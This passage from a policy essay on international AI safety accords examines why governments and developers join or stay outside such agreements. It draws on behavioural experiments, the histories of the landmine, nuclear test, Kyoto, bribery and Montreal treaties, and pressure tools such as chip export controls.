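*Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that best separates harmful conduct from inaction. The researchers gave each of 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania 100 units, worth $10, and gave the same amount to a charity the student chose. The student could take some of the charity's money, give it some of their own, or do neither. Other participants rated taking as inappropriate, and both giving and doing neither as appropriate. At the end, the researchers paid one student in each session, and that student's charity, according to one of the student's choices.

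In the first round, 42% to 45% of students took money, 36% to 41% left it alone, and 16% to 19% gave. They then made the same decision 19 more times, in groups of two or four. Students within a group were not competing, because no student's choice affected what other students or their charities received.

Students who could not see one another's choices hardly changed their behaviour. Their charities ended up with an average of 4.9 units less per round than at the start, which was not a significant change. When students could see what others in their group chose, the fall was 21.9 units.

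Students tended to follow others in taking but not in showing restraint. For every unit that the others had taken on average in the previous round, a student gave about 0.24 units less or took that much more. The others' giving had no significant effect, and neither did an average of zero. An average of zero usually meant that the others had left the money alone, though in a group of four it could also mean that one had taken and another had given. The estimate for this case is too imprecise to rule out an effect of a few units.

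Students who had taken no money in the first round were still susceptible to bad examples. In later rounds they took an average of 30.8 units if they could see the others' choices, compared with 13.0 if they could not. An AI developer that has stayed out of an accord and quietly kept to its old safety practices could be similarly susceptible.

A developer that carries on as before could be compared either to a participant who leaves the money alone or to one who takes it, depending on what people regard as normal. Once an accord has made carrying on as usual seem inappropriate, an outsider that changes nothing will start to look like a violator. An accord that strengthens a norm could therefore also create more visible violations of it, which others might copy.

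Students did follow good examples when they knew they had something in common with the others. Before the game, Bicchieri and colleagues asked everyone when Philadelphia's baseball team had last won the World Series. In one version of the experiment, students could see which of the others had answered correctly and what they had given to or taken from their charities. They then gave about 0.20 units more for every unit the others had given, and 0.12 units less for every unit the others had taken. Their giving fell by only 7.5 units on average, and after statistical controls this did not differ significantly from the change among students who saw nothing about the others.

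In groups where everyone had answered alike, both giving and taking spread. In mixed groups, only the spread of taking was significant, although the two kinds of group did not differ significantly in how strongly giving spread. It is surprising that such a trivial similarity could matter this much, and Bicchieri and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed another version, with the answers shown at random, to be sure that similarity, rather than the extra information, was the cause.

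If governments behave at all like the participants in these experiments, an outsider would be more likely to copy restraint by a country it identifies with. A Japanese developer might follow Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list of Paris Call signatories, more readily than Anthropic. Officials in Beijing who agree with the editorial that called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" would probably not follow Anthropic's example, but they might still point to an American company's careless release to justify a careless release of their own.

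### Open dissent and silence

Open dissent can make it easier for others to dissent. In a study by Asch (1952), each person told the group which of three lines they judged to be as long as another line. Only one person in each group was a real participant. The others worked for the experimenter and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer.

*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that 123 participants gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time when the rest of the group was unanimously wrong. When more than 80% of the group, but not all of it, agreed on the wrong answer, participants answered correctly 95% of the time, according to *Rethinking conformity and imitation*. So a few dissenters removed most of the majority's influence. Most answers were correct even against a unanimous group, and *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that psychologists have given too much attention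 to the roughly three-quarters of participants who went along with the group at least once, and too little to how often people resisted.

Franzen and Mader repeated the line-judging study in Bern with 210 participants, each of whom sat with five people working for the researchers. The error rate was 33%. It fell to 25% when participants earned money for correct answers, so the payment weakened the group's influence but did not remove it. On political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, participants went along with the group 38% of the time. Signing an accord is more like stating a political opinion than judging a line, because no one can see who is right just by looking.

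A government that doubts an accord but does not want to be the only one outside it may find it easier to stay out once another government has refused to sign. The influence of one dissenter does not depend on whether the dissenter is right, at least when the truth is less obvious than the length of a line, which is what Asch's participants judged. A refusal would therefore be good if the accord were mistaken, as Asch's majorities were, but it would give other governments an excuse to ignore the danger if the accord's assessment of that danger were correct.

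Some people are more sensitive to a majority than others. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) describes an experiment in which 170 American students discussed torture online. They went along with the majority more in public than in private, but those with strong moral convictions about torture resisted more in both settings. An American official who opposes all international regulation of AI on principle may therefore care little about how many countries have signed, while one with no firm view could be more open to influence.

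Asch's procedure cannot reveal the effect of silence, because everyone had to answer. Two other studies in Capuano and Chekroun's review come closer.

In the Netherlands, Bolderdijk and Cornelissen (2022) asked 93 vegetarians and vegans to sign a petition for more vegan food. When most of the people around them had refused, the participants avoided signing too, though they presumably supported the cause. Visible refusals can thus keep sympathisers from signing. A government that privately shares the signatories' fears about AI might also decline to sign if most of its allies had openly done so.

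Pham and Buchsbaum (2020) showed 250 four- and five-year-olds videos in which a majority favoured one option in a task about language or cause and effect. The children followed the majority more when its members had explicitly rejected the alternative than when those members did not know about it or could not see it. So the children seem to have considered why people had not chosen the alternative. If officials do the same, they will treat a government's refusal to sign an accord as stronger evidence against the accord than an abstention by a government that is still studying it.

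Experiments with preschool children are weak evidence about how foreign ministries behave. Officials also have reasons for suspicion that children lack. They may interpret a long silence as a polite refusal, especially if the silent government has had plenty of time to decide.

### How much the size of the majority matters

Organisers of accords often announce how many countries have signed. *Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019) reviews experiments on whether people are influenced by how many others support an answer. Participants who answered in private and wanted to be accurate were usually more likely to adopt an answer if more people supported it. Those who answered in public and mainly wanted to fit in were influenced more by whether the others were unanimous than by how many there were.

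A government that hasn't signed and wants to know how dangerous AI is should care about the number of well-informed signatories. One that is worried about its reputation may care more about whether others have also stayed out. For such a government, the absence of one prominent country like the United States could remove much of the pressure from a long list of signatories.

Researchers disagree about how strongly people follow majorities. Suppose 70% of the countries a government compares itself with have signed an accord. If the government follows majorities in proportion to their size, there is a 70% chance that it is inclined to sign. According to one theory, people follow majorities more than proportionally, so the chance might be 85%. According to another, minorities have more influence than their numbers would suggest, so it might be 60%. Mercier and Morin conclude that the evidence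 does not settle the question. If the first theory is right, a few extra signatures matter most when about half of the group has signed, and organisers should concentrate on reaching that point. If the second is right, support will not surge at that point, and a few holdouts can keep others from joining for a long time.

A majority's view is stronger evidence when its members judge independently. If eleven governments each have a 60% chance of being right about a risk and judge it independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the first, it will be right 60% of the time. Mercier and Morin report that people sometimes allow for such copying and sometimes overlook it. In one experiment, participants consistently underestimated how likely a majority was to choose the better of two options. Governments may therefore give too little weight to a long list of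 signatories who examined the evidence separately, and too much to a list of signatories who followed an ally.

Voters could also put pressure on a government to join. Political scientists have tested how people react to learning what share of the public supports a policy, and Mercier and Morin found no consistent effect. Participants sometimes moved towards the majority and sometimes towards the minority. Several studies found that the quality of the arguments mattered more than how many people held each view, and people often accepted a strong argument from a minority and rejected a weak one from a majority. These studies were about the views of other citizens, not the actions of other countries. Voters might care more about what other countries do, because it affects how much good their own country's restraint would achieve. Still, based on these results, campaigners in a country that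 has not signed have some reason to explain the danger rather than just point out how many others have signed.

The table shows which kind of non-joining each study involved, along with one obstacle to applying its results to governments.

| Study | Kind of non-joining | Effect on outsiders or others | Obstacle to applying it to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and colleagues | Silently declining to commit, then free to keep everything | Members often voted down partial coalitions, which made joining pay better than staying out | Outsiders could not win anything from members, as they could in an AI race |
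| Dannenberg and colleagues | Silently declining to commit, with no vote by members | Outsiders contributed at most about 9, compared with 12.3 in groups without a coalition, perhaps because generous players joined | An outsider's most profitable choice did not depend on what members did |
| Faillo and colleagues, described by Cecchini Manara and colleagues | Absence from the group's agreement | Less compliance in groups with a newcomer | The researchers chose who would be the newcomer, but states decide for themselves to stay out |
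| Bicchieri and colleagues | Acting against a norm, or doing nothing | Taking spread, doing nothing had no significant effect, and giving spread only among similar people | One person decided alone, without colleagues, voters or allies to answer to |
| Asch, and Franzen and Mader | Open dissent | In Asch's work, errors fell from about a third to 5% once the majority was not unanimous | Participants had seconds to answer, while governments have months |
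| Bolderdijk and Cornelissen, described by Capuano and Chekroun | Open refusal by a majority | Sympathisers avoided signing | A petition imposes no duties on those who sign it |
| Pham and Buchsbaum, described by Capuano and Chekroun | Explicit rejection, compared with ignorance | Rejection had more influence | Children had no interests of their own at stake |
| Polling studies, reviewed by Mercier and Morin | Holding a minority opinion | No consistent effect | A change in public opinion may not change a government's policy |

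## What outsiders did under earlier treaties

Governments that stayed outside earlier treaties had far more at stake than the participants in these experiments. An army that gives up a weapon may lose ground in the next war, and a country that taxes its own pollution may lose factories to one that does not. Treaties on landmines, nuclear tests, carbon emissions and bribery show how outsiders behaved under such risks, though in each case something other than the treaty might explain what they did.

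### Landmines and the states that kept them

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The United States, China, India, Pakistan and Russia did not join, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Convention*.

In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower treats the landmine ban as a hard test of whether a treaty can influence powerful states that reject it. Bower argues that states form a society, where a treaty creates expectations about proper conduct that put pressure on outsiders as well as members. Bower concludes that the treaty set a powerful new standard and changed the behaviour of outsiders, including the United States. The Arms Control Association also considers many non-members to be complying in practice,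 because they do not use mines and have chosen to destroy stocks.

Most countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty do not appear to be making antipersonnel mines. *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) counted 166 members of the treaty and 31 non-members. It listed 12 of the non-members as producers, but eight of them only because they had not promised never to make mines again. The other four, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, seemed to be actively producing or developing them. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, the governments of Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea, all non-members, used mines, and Iran advertised some for export.

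Most outsiders neither made nor laid mines, but many might have refrained even without a treaty, since a state at peace has little reason to mine its own land. The two outsiders that fought large ground wars in this period, Myanmar and Russia, used mines extensively. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) records that Myanmar's armed forces have used them every year since the first edition in 1999.

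*Building a Norm* (Neufeld, 2005) found that states outside the landmine ban moved towards it. Neufeld used a test that came out of a dispute between two political scientists. Robert Jervis had argued that international institutions change which options states consider. Randall Schweller replied that it is hard to disprove a claim about things that never happened, and proposed checking whether states depart from an institution's standards more or less often over time.

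Twenty years later, the same test gives a less favourable result. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the number of outsiders that made mines or kept the option open had risen from 12 to 15. The same four were still active, and Poland, which had just left the treaty, had joined them. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign against mines and contributes to the Monitor, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate how badly the ban is doing, though it might exaggerate the danger to rally support.

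Neufeld also expected the ban to keep spreading, on the grounds that it had passed a tipping point after which support grows by itself. But no state joined between the end of 2017 and March 2025. More than 160 states were already members, so the remaining governments evidently had reasons for staying out that did not depend on how many others had joined. Lebanon did join in May 2026, while still in conflict, so other states may still join.

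### American policy in both directions

The United States has changed its landmine policy so often that it offers something close to a series of before-and-after comparisons.

| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| October 1992 | Stops exporting antipersonnel mines |
| February 2004 | Announces that it will not join the treaty |
| 2014 | Bans production and acquisition, allows use only on the Korean peninsula, and says it means to join eventually |
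| 2020 | Allows production, and use anywhere, of mines that disable themselves |
| June 2022 | Returns roughly to the 2014 policy |
| November and December 2024 | Announces two transfers of mines to Ukraine |
| December 2025 | Lifts the geographic limits on use again |

American conduct changed much less than policy did. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that, before the latest policy reversal, the United States had used antipersonnel mines in only one incident since the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, had produced no new ones, and had transferred them only to Ukraine. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

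The treaty cannot have caused the export moratorium, which came five years earlier. American rules also cannot fully explain why American forces laid no mines, since there is no known case of them doing so even after the first Trump administration allowed it in 2020. Commanders may have feared the criticism, or they may never have fought a war in which mines would have helped much.

The wording of the 2022 policy is better evidence of the Ottawa Convention's influence. It promised that the United States would not "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone outside Korea to do what the treaty prohibits. The treaty's own ban on helping others is very similar, and a government that had only lost interest in mines would not have needed to adopt it. The promise lasted about two and a half years, until President Biden's administration sent mines to Ukraine, a treaty member that could not lawfully accept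 them. The following year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military that mines were a "force multiplier" in a very dangerous security environment, according to Common Dreams' *'Devastating': Amnesty Rips Hegseth Memo Reversing Limits on Landmines* (2025). The US Department of Defense had given a similar reason in 2020, when it said that the strategic environment had changed since 2016. An outsider that adopts a treaty's rules as policy can drop them with a memo, without the six months' notice that the Ottawa Convention requires from members who withdraw.

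Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the 2026 Landmine Monitor as finding visual evidence that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The treaty covers only antipersonnel mines, so this evidence would not by itself show a departure from the ban.

The United States acted similarly on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It never joined the 2008 convention that bans them, but it has not used them in its own operations since 2009. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) attributes this to the stigma against the weapons. In early 2026 the press reported that the Pentagon had agreed to buy at least $210 million worth from an Israeli manufacturer. In both cases the United States held back for years, perhaps because of the stigma, until officials decided that they needed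 the weapon.

### How an outsider's war led members to leave

In the winter of 2025–26, five countries became the first to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five are close to Russia, and they gave its full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason.

Russia, which was outside the treaty, had laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since February 2022, but the timing and the armies' own statements suggest that this led the members to leave only indirectly. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces did not consider the mines a "critical and necessary capability". An assessment by Latvia's armed forces in January 2024 advised against leaving, and their commander said that far more efficient weapons existed. In December 2024, nearly three years into the war, Estonia's commander told a parliamentary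 committee that there was currently no need to withdraw.

Three months later, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal. They cited growing military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus, and the need for "flexibility and freedom of choice". They therefore gave Russia's general behaviour as their reason, rather than any advantage it had gained from mines. Finland's prime minister announced similar plans two weeks later, while saying that the country faced no immediate military threat.

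The rules on withdrawal probably help explain why some states left the mine ban treaty before they were at war. A member must give six months' notice, and the notice does not take effect if the member is in an armed conflict when the six months end. A government that thinks it might need mines in a war therefore has to leave in peacetime. Ukraine, already at war, could not withdraw lawfully, so it announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. The other members said the treaty does not allow this, and Ukraine has since produced and used mines. The clause was meant to keep states bound when the ban matters most, but it also gives members that fear a war a reason to leave early. An AI agreement that barred withdrawal during a crisis could also lead members to leave early if they feared that an outsider might provoke one.

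The five had been members in good standing who attended meetings, voted for the yearly United Nations resolution in favour of the treaty, and condemned Russia's use of mines. As in the model of norms and payoffs, they could leave once the disadvantages of restraint seemed too great, even if they still thought mines were wrong.

Leaving as a group may also have made withdrawal easier. The other members responded mildly. At their meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret", and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. A small state leaving alone might have met with a harsher reaction, though there is no such case to compare.

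The effects could now spread beyond these five. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, and its officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland plans to begin producing a million mines in 2028. Both figures are for planned mines, not mines already in the ground, and a later government could cancel either plan.

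### Nuclear tests in the open air

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground. France and China refused to join, and China called the treaty a fraud. Both countries were at an earlier stage of developing nuclear weapons than the three founders, which had already tested hydrogen bombs.

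France and China, which did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, showed little sign of holding back at first. China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. France had been testing underground in Algeria, but in 1966 it moved to French Polynesia and resumed atmospheric tests, carrying out more than 40 there over the next eight years. France's last atmospheric test was in September 1974, 11 years after the treaty, and China's was in October 1980, 17 years after it.

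Australia and New Zealand, worried about fallout from French nuclear tests, took France to the International Court of Justice in May 1973, and New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area. In June the court asked France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and tested again that summer and the next. During 1974 its government announced that it would test underground after that year's series. In December the court ruled that these public statements legally bound France, so it did not need to decide whether atmospheric testing was unlawful.

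Although the treaty gave Australia and New Zealand no legal claim against France, it may have helped them politically by making open-air tests look like something responsible nuclear powers had given up. But France had tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1968, and by 1974 it had less need for open-air tests. China's case is even harder to interpret. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and began testing underground in 1969, but continued open-air tests for another 11 years. It may have stopped because it no longer gained much from them, which would explain the timing at least as well as pressure from a norm would.

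France and China kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but the test ban's founders did not resume their own atmospheric tests in response. Russia's conduct, however, drove five members out of the Mine Ban Treaty. The difference is probably that the test ban demanded so little. The Americans and the Soviets kept improving their weapons underground, so an outsider testing in the open air was not catching up at their expense. An AI agreement would have the same advantage if it closed off one dangerous method of development and left a safer one available, but not if it stopped development altogether.

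### Emissions and bribes that moved elsewhere

Landmines and nuclear tests show outsiders carrying on with something or giving it up. With emissions and bribes, the worry is leakage.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of most industrial countries. The United States signed but never ratified it. China and India ratified it, but as developing countries they had no limits to meet. If a steelmaker in a country with a limit closed a furnace, its customers might buy instead from a Chinese mill that burned more coal per ton of steel.

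*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), by the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, estimates the carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods that 40 countries traded with one another between 1995 and 2007, including emissions from making the parts and materials. The economists compared how the carbon emitted in making goods traded between pairs of countries changed when only one of the pair took on an emissions limit under the Kyoto Protocol. When a country took on a limit, the carbon emitted in making its imports from countries without limits rose by about 8% as a result, and the carbon emitted per dollar of those imports rose by about 3%.

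Their earlier paper, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), examined how this affected the countries with limits. Because countries that expected to cut emissions anyway may have been readier to accept a limit, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for a general willingness to join treaties. They assumed that joining the court does not itself affect emissions. They estimated that a Kyoto limit cut a country's domestic emissions by about 7%, but that imports made up the difference, so its carbon footprint (the emissions caused by everything its people consumed) did not fall.

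Taken at face value, that is close to complete leakage. In the ten-state example, 70% leakage was enough to make any partial agreement pointless. But China also joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, shortly before many countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports would have risen sharply without any climate treaty. Importers with limits and importers without them both bought more from China, so comparing the two should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. The court-membership method also fails if governments that join international courts tend to adopt green policies for other reasons.

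The 1997 OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires its members to prosecute their own companies for bribing officials abroad. If a firm from a member country stops paying bribes, a firm from a non-member country competing for the same licence has one less bribe to beat, so it has more reason to pay one.

*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (2021), by Terrence Chapman, Nathan Jensen, Edmund Malesky and Scott Wolford, used surveys of foreign firms in Vietnam to examine whether the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention increased bribery by firms from countries outside it. Firms rarely admit to bribery, so the surveys didn't ask about it directly. A random half of the firms saw a list of harmless activities and reported only how many they had engaged in. The other half did the same with a list that also included bribery. For example, if the first half reported an average of 2.0 activities and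 the second 2.3, about 30% of firms paid bribes. The researchers found signs that firms from outside the convention bribed more as its members came under closer scrutiny.

That result concerns one country where officials expected bribes, and the effect should be weaker where bribes rarely win contracts. But under both Kyoto and the bribery convention, unlike the landmine and test bans, members and outsiders were selling to the same customers, so restraint by one directly raised the reward for the other. Most frontier AI developers also sell to the same customers, which makes these two treaties more worrying precedents for a limit on releasing models than the Mine Ban Treaty is.

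### Armed groups that cannot join

Rebel armies lay mines too, but only states can join the Mine Ban Treaty. Geneva Call, a non-governmental organisation founded in 1998, offers rebel groups a "deed of commitment" instead. A group that signs it promises not to use, produce or transfer antipersonnel mines, to help clear them, and to let Geneva Call check that it complies. By the end of 2014, 50 groups from ten countries had signed.

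*International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, found that few rebel groups followed their governments. Of the 41 groups in its count, which runs to 2009, five signed after their government had joined the treaty and three signed before their government joined. The other 33 signed in countries whose government still had not joined, 17 of them in Somalia.

To explain this, Gleditsch and colleagues built a model in which the government decides whether to sign, then the rebels decide, and a government that stayed out gets a second chance if the rebels sign. Each side loses something by giving up mines and gains when the other side gives them up. The government also wins reputational credit for signing first. It wins none for signing after the rebels, and loses twice that credit if the rebels sign and it never does.

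Suppose the credit is worth 2 and a government would keep any promise it made. If mines are worth 1 to its army, it signs at once. If they are worth 3, signing first would leave it 1 worse off, so it waits. But once the rebels have signed, it would lose 4 by staying out and only 3 by signing, so it joins. If mines are worth 5, it never signs. The rebels can therefore have a military reason to sign first, because their signature may shame the government into giving up its own mines.

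In Sudan, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army signed first, in October 2001, and the government joined the treaty two years later. Rebels do not always sign after their government joins. Colombia's government joined in 2000, but Geneva Call tried without success from 2006 to get the FARC rebels to sign.

The statistical support is thin. Governments joined in 3 of 37 observations where a group had signed, compared with 5 of about 150 where none had. Governments that had been using mines were less likely to join, as the model predicts. The number of other countries that had ratified made no significant difference, which offers little support for the hope that wide ratification will bring in the rest. But so few governments joined in these years that the study could have missed a real effect.

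In a simple comparison, governments that joined the treaty were more likely to refrain from using mines, but the difference vanished once Gleditsch and colleagues took account of the rebels' decisions about signing. Among rebel groups, the deed seemed to restrain mine use only after the researchers allowed for which groups chose to sign. The measure of mine use was crude, since it also counted bombs that fighters set off by remote control, which neither the treaty nor the deed is mainly about. Signing sometimes changed nothing. The Sudanese rebels, for example, had already stopped using mines when they signed.

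Like these groups, AI developers are not directly included in treaties between states, but they can make promises of their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call without the American government, which put them in the same position as the 33 groups whose governments had not joined.

The comparison between AI companies and rebel groups does not go much further. A government at war gains when rebels give up their mines, but the American government gains no similar advantage when OpenAI slows down, and it may fear that China will benefit. Embarrassment is therefore the only pressure on it, and President Trump has shown no sign of embarrassment on this subject. A company also depends on its government in ways that a rebel army does not. Officials can prosecute it, refuse it contracts, or press it to supply the military with a system it would rather hold back. A developer's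 promise is therefore less likely to last than a rebel group's if its government dislikes the promise, but more likely to last if the government makes it law.

### When a treaty rule binds outsiders anyway

So far, outsiders have been legally free to ignore these treaties. That can change if a treaty's rule becomes part of customary international law, which consists of general practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to.

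The leading case on whether a treaty's rules can bind countries outside it is *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969). Under a 1958 convention, neighbouring countries were to divide the continental shelf along a line at equal distance from their coasts. West Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule bound West Germany anyway because it had become customary law. The International Court of Justice disagreed, and explained what evidence it would have needed to find that the rule had become custom.

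The rule must be general enough to serve as law for everyone. The court doubted that the equal-distance rule was, partly because the convention let its members opt out of it. State practice must also be extensive and nearly uniform, and include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. Landlocked countries, for example, could not have established a rule for dividing the seabed by agreeing among themselves. Finally, states must follow the rule out of a sense of legal duty, not just from habit or convenience.

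The landmine ban has well over 150 members, yet it probably fails on two of these points. Several states with the largest armies have not joined, and some of them openly use mines. American restraint counts for little because the United States never described it as a legal duty. When the Pentagon loosened its mine rules in 2020, it said that its international legal obligations had not changed. It acknowledged a separate, weaker set of rules on mines that the United States had accepted by treaty.

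A state can also avoid being bound by a rule that does become custom if it objects while the rule is still forming and keeps objecting. The United Nations' International Law Commission restated this exception for persistent objectors in 2018. Under its version, the state must object clearly and to other states. The restatement leaves aside the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart.

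For AI, the specially affected states would surely include the United States and China, so a rule that both ignored could hardly become customary law, however many others followed it. Practice under a voluntary text like the Paris Call would do little to create such law either, because the signatories do not claim to be legally bound. If binding rules on frontier AI did develop, a government that had objected to a particular rule from the beginning could claim an exemption. That would be much harder for a government that had only said it was still considering its response, as Japan's did in November 2026.

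## Exclusion and pressure: making it costly to stay outside

A treaty can rarely bind a state that has not joined it, but its signatories can penalize that state for staying out. They can refuse to buy its goods or sell it computer chips, and some proposals even include disabling its data centres.

Pressure such as chip controls changes an outsider's incentives but not necessarily its views. A government that joins an AI agreement only to keep its access to chips may still think the danger is exaggerated. It then has a reason to cheat secretly, and to leave once it can make its own chips. A government that had come to fear losing control of AI would want to hold back even if the controls lapsed. Such pressure may also make a leader's warnings less persuasive.

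### Ten states with a penalty

In the ten-state example, four states hold back and the other six free ride. Suppose each signatory also imposes a loss of 1 on every outsider, perhaps by closing its market. With *k* members, an outsider earns 3*k* − *k* = 2*k*. If it joins, it earns 3(*k* + 1) − 10.

| Current members | Outsider earns by staying out | Outsider earns by joining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
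| 6 | 12 | 11 |
| 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 17 |
| 9 | 18 | 20 |

Full membership is now stable, because each of the ten states earns 20 and one that left would get only 18. But the group of four is stable too, and an outsider still prefers not to join it. A group of five, six or seven would lose members until it was back to four, while a group of more than eight would grow to ten. At exactly eight, a member gains nothing by leaving and an outsider gains by joining. The tipping point is therefore seven, the number of signatories above which each remaining outsider does better by joining.

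Penalties that fail to bring outsiders in are worse than none. With four members and no penalties, the ten states gain 80 in total. Penalties reduce this to 56, because each of the six outsiders loses 4 and no additional state holds back.

The larger the penalty, the fewer signatories it takes to reach the tipping point. If each signatory imposes a loss of *p*, the tipping point is 7/*p*. If *p* were 0.5, the tipping point would be 14, more than the total number of states, so the penalty could never bring everyone in. If *p* were 2, it would be 3.5, so the original four members would be enough to start the rest joining.

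The example leaves out the losses to members from imposing penalties. A country that stops trading with an outsider loses a supplier or a customer. If each member lost 0.5 for every outsider penalised, four members facing six outsiders would lose 3 each and end up worse off than with no agreement, while nine members facing one outsider would lose only 0.5 each. Members of a small coalition therefore lose the most by applying pressure and gain the least from it, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt their threats.

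### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, included such penalties. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed it that September. It could take effect only after at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so from the start its members had a large market that they could close to non-members.

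Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in stages. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members by January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. An amendment agreed in 1990 required members to stop exporting CFCs to non-members from January 1993. From May 1993, members that had accepted a list of products, including refrigerators and car air conditioners, could not import those products from non-members if they contained CFCs.

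Several important outsiders joined as these bans approached. China acceded in June 1991, the month the parties adopted the product list. South Korea followed in February 1992 and India in June 1992. By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The dates are consistent with the tipping-point explanation but don't prove it. China and India had also held out for money, and joined only after the parties agreed in June 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries. Chemical companies were also finding substitutes for CFCs, so joining required less sacrifice each year. South Korea's accession is slightly better evidence for the explanation, because the country exported refrigerators and cars and so had more to lose from the product ban.

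The parties could exempt an outsider from the import bans if they found that it met the treaty's controls on CFCs and had reported its data. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would give a government that dislikes international institutions a reason to test its models properly, even without joining.

The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator but would find none in these goods, and in 1993 the parties decided that the ban was not feasible.

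### Certification, market access and chips

That problem would affect jurisdictional certification, first proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023). An international body would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, according to how well their governments regulate AI. Participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export chips and other specialised inputs to them.

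The countries with the largest import markets could apply the most pressure, and it would fall mainly on exporters. A carmaker that lost foreign orders because its government was uncertified would have a strong reason to lobby that government. But nobody could tell from a shirt whether the clothing company had planned its production with an uncertified model. An import ban would also put little pressure on a military laboratory, and the proposal covers only civilian AI.

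The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already makes access to a large market conditional on following safety rules. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

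The Act applies to American and Chinese developers that want European customers. It has much less effect on a developer that sells only at home or keeps its most capable model for internal use. It also puts no special pressure on governments to join an agreement, because an American company has the same duties whether or not the United States has signed one.

Europe may also hesitate to press hard. Eight companies, including Airbus, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML, formed a coalition in December 2026 and called for looser European regulation, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

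A handful of countries can exert more direct pressure through their control of chips. The supply chain is narrow, according to a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the smallest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. A government that wants to train a frontier model without chips from this supply chain has to rebuild most of it.

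An outsider can also rent chips it cannot buy. In November 2026 the United States moved to close this gap with a rule that BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said was "to address remote access" to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, so the rule also puts pressure on states that did not write it and are not its main target.

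One country may impose a penalty that another pays for. IO+ reports that the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose it. In the ten-state example each member bears its own costs, but here the United States would get much of the strategic benefit while ASML, a Dutch company, would lose the sales.

### How the proposal to halt superintelligence treats outsiders

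The fullest plan for using this power is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI that includes a complete draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

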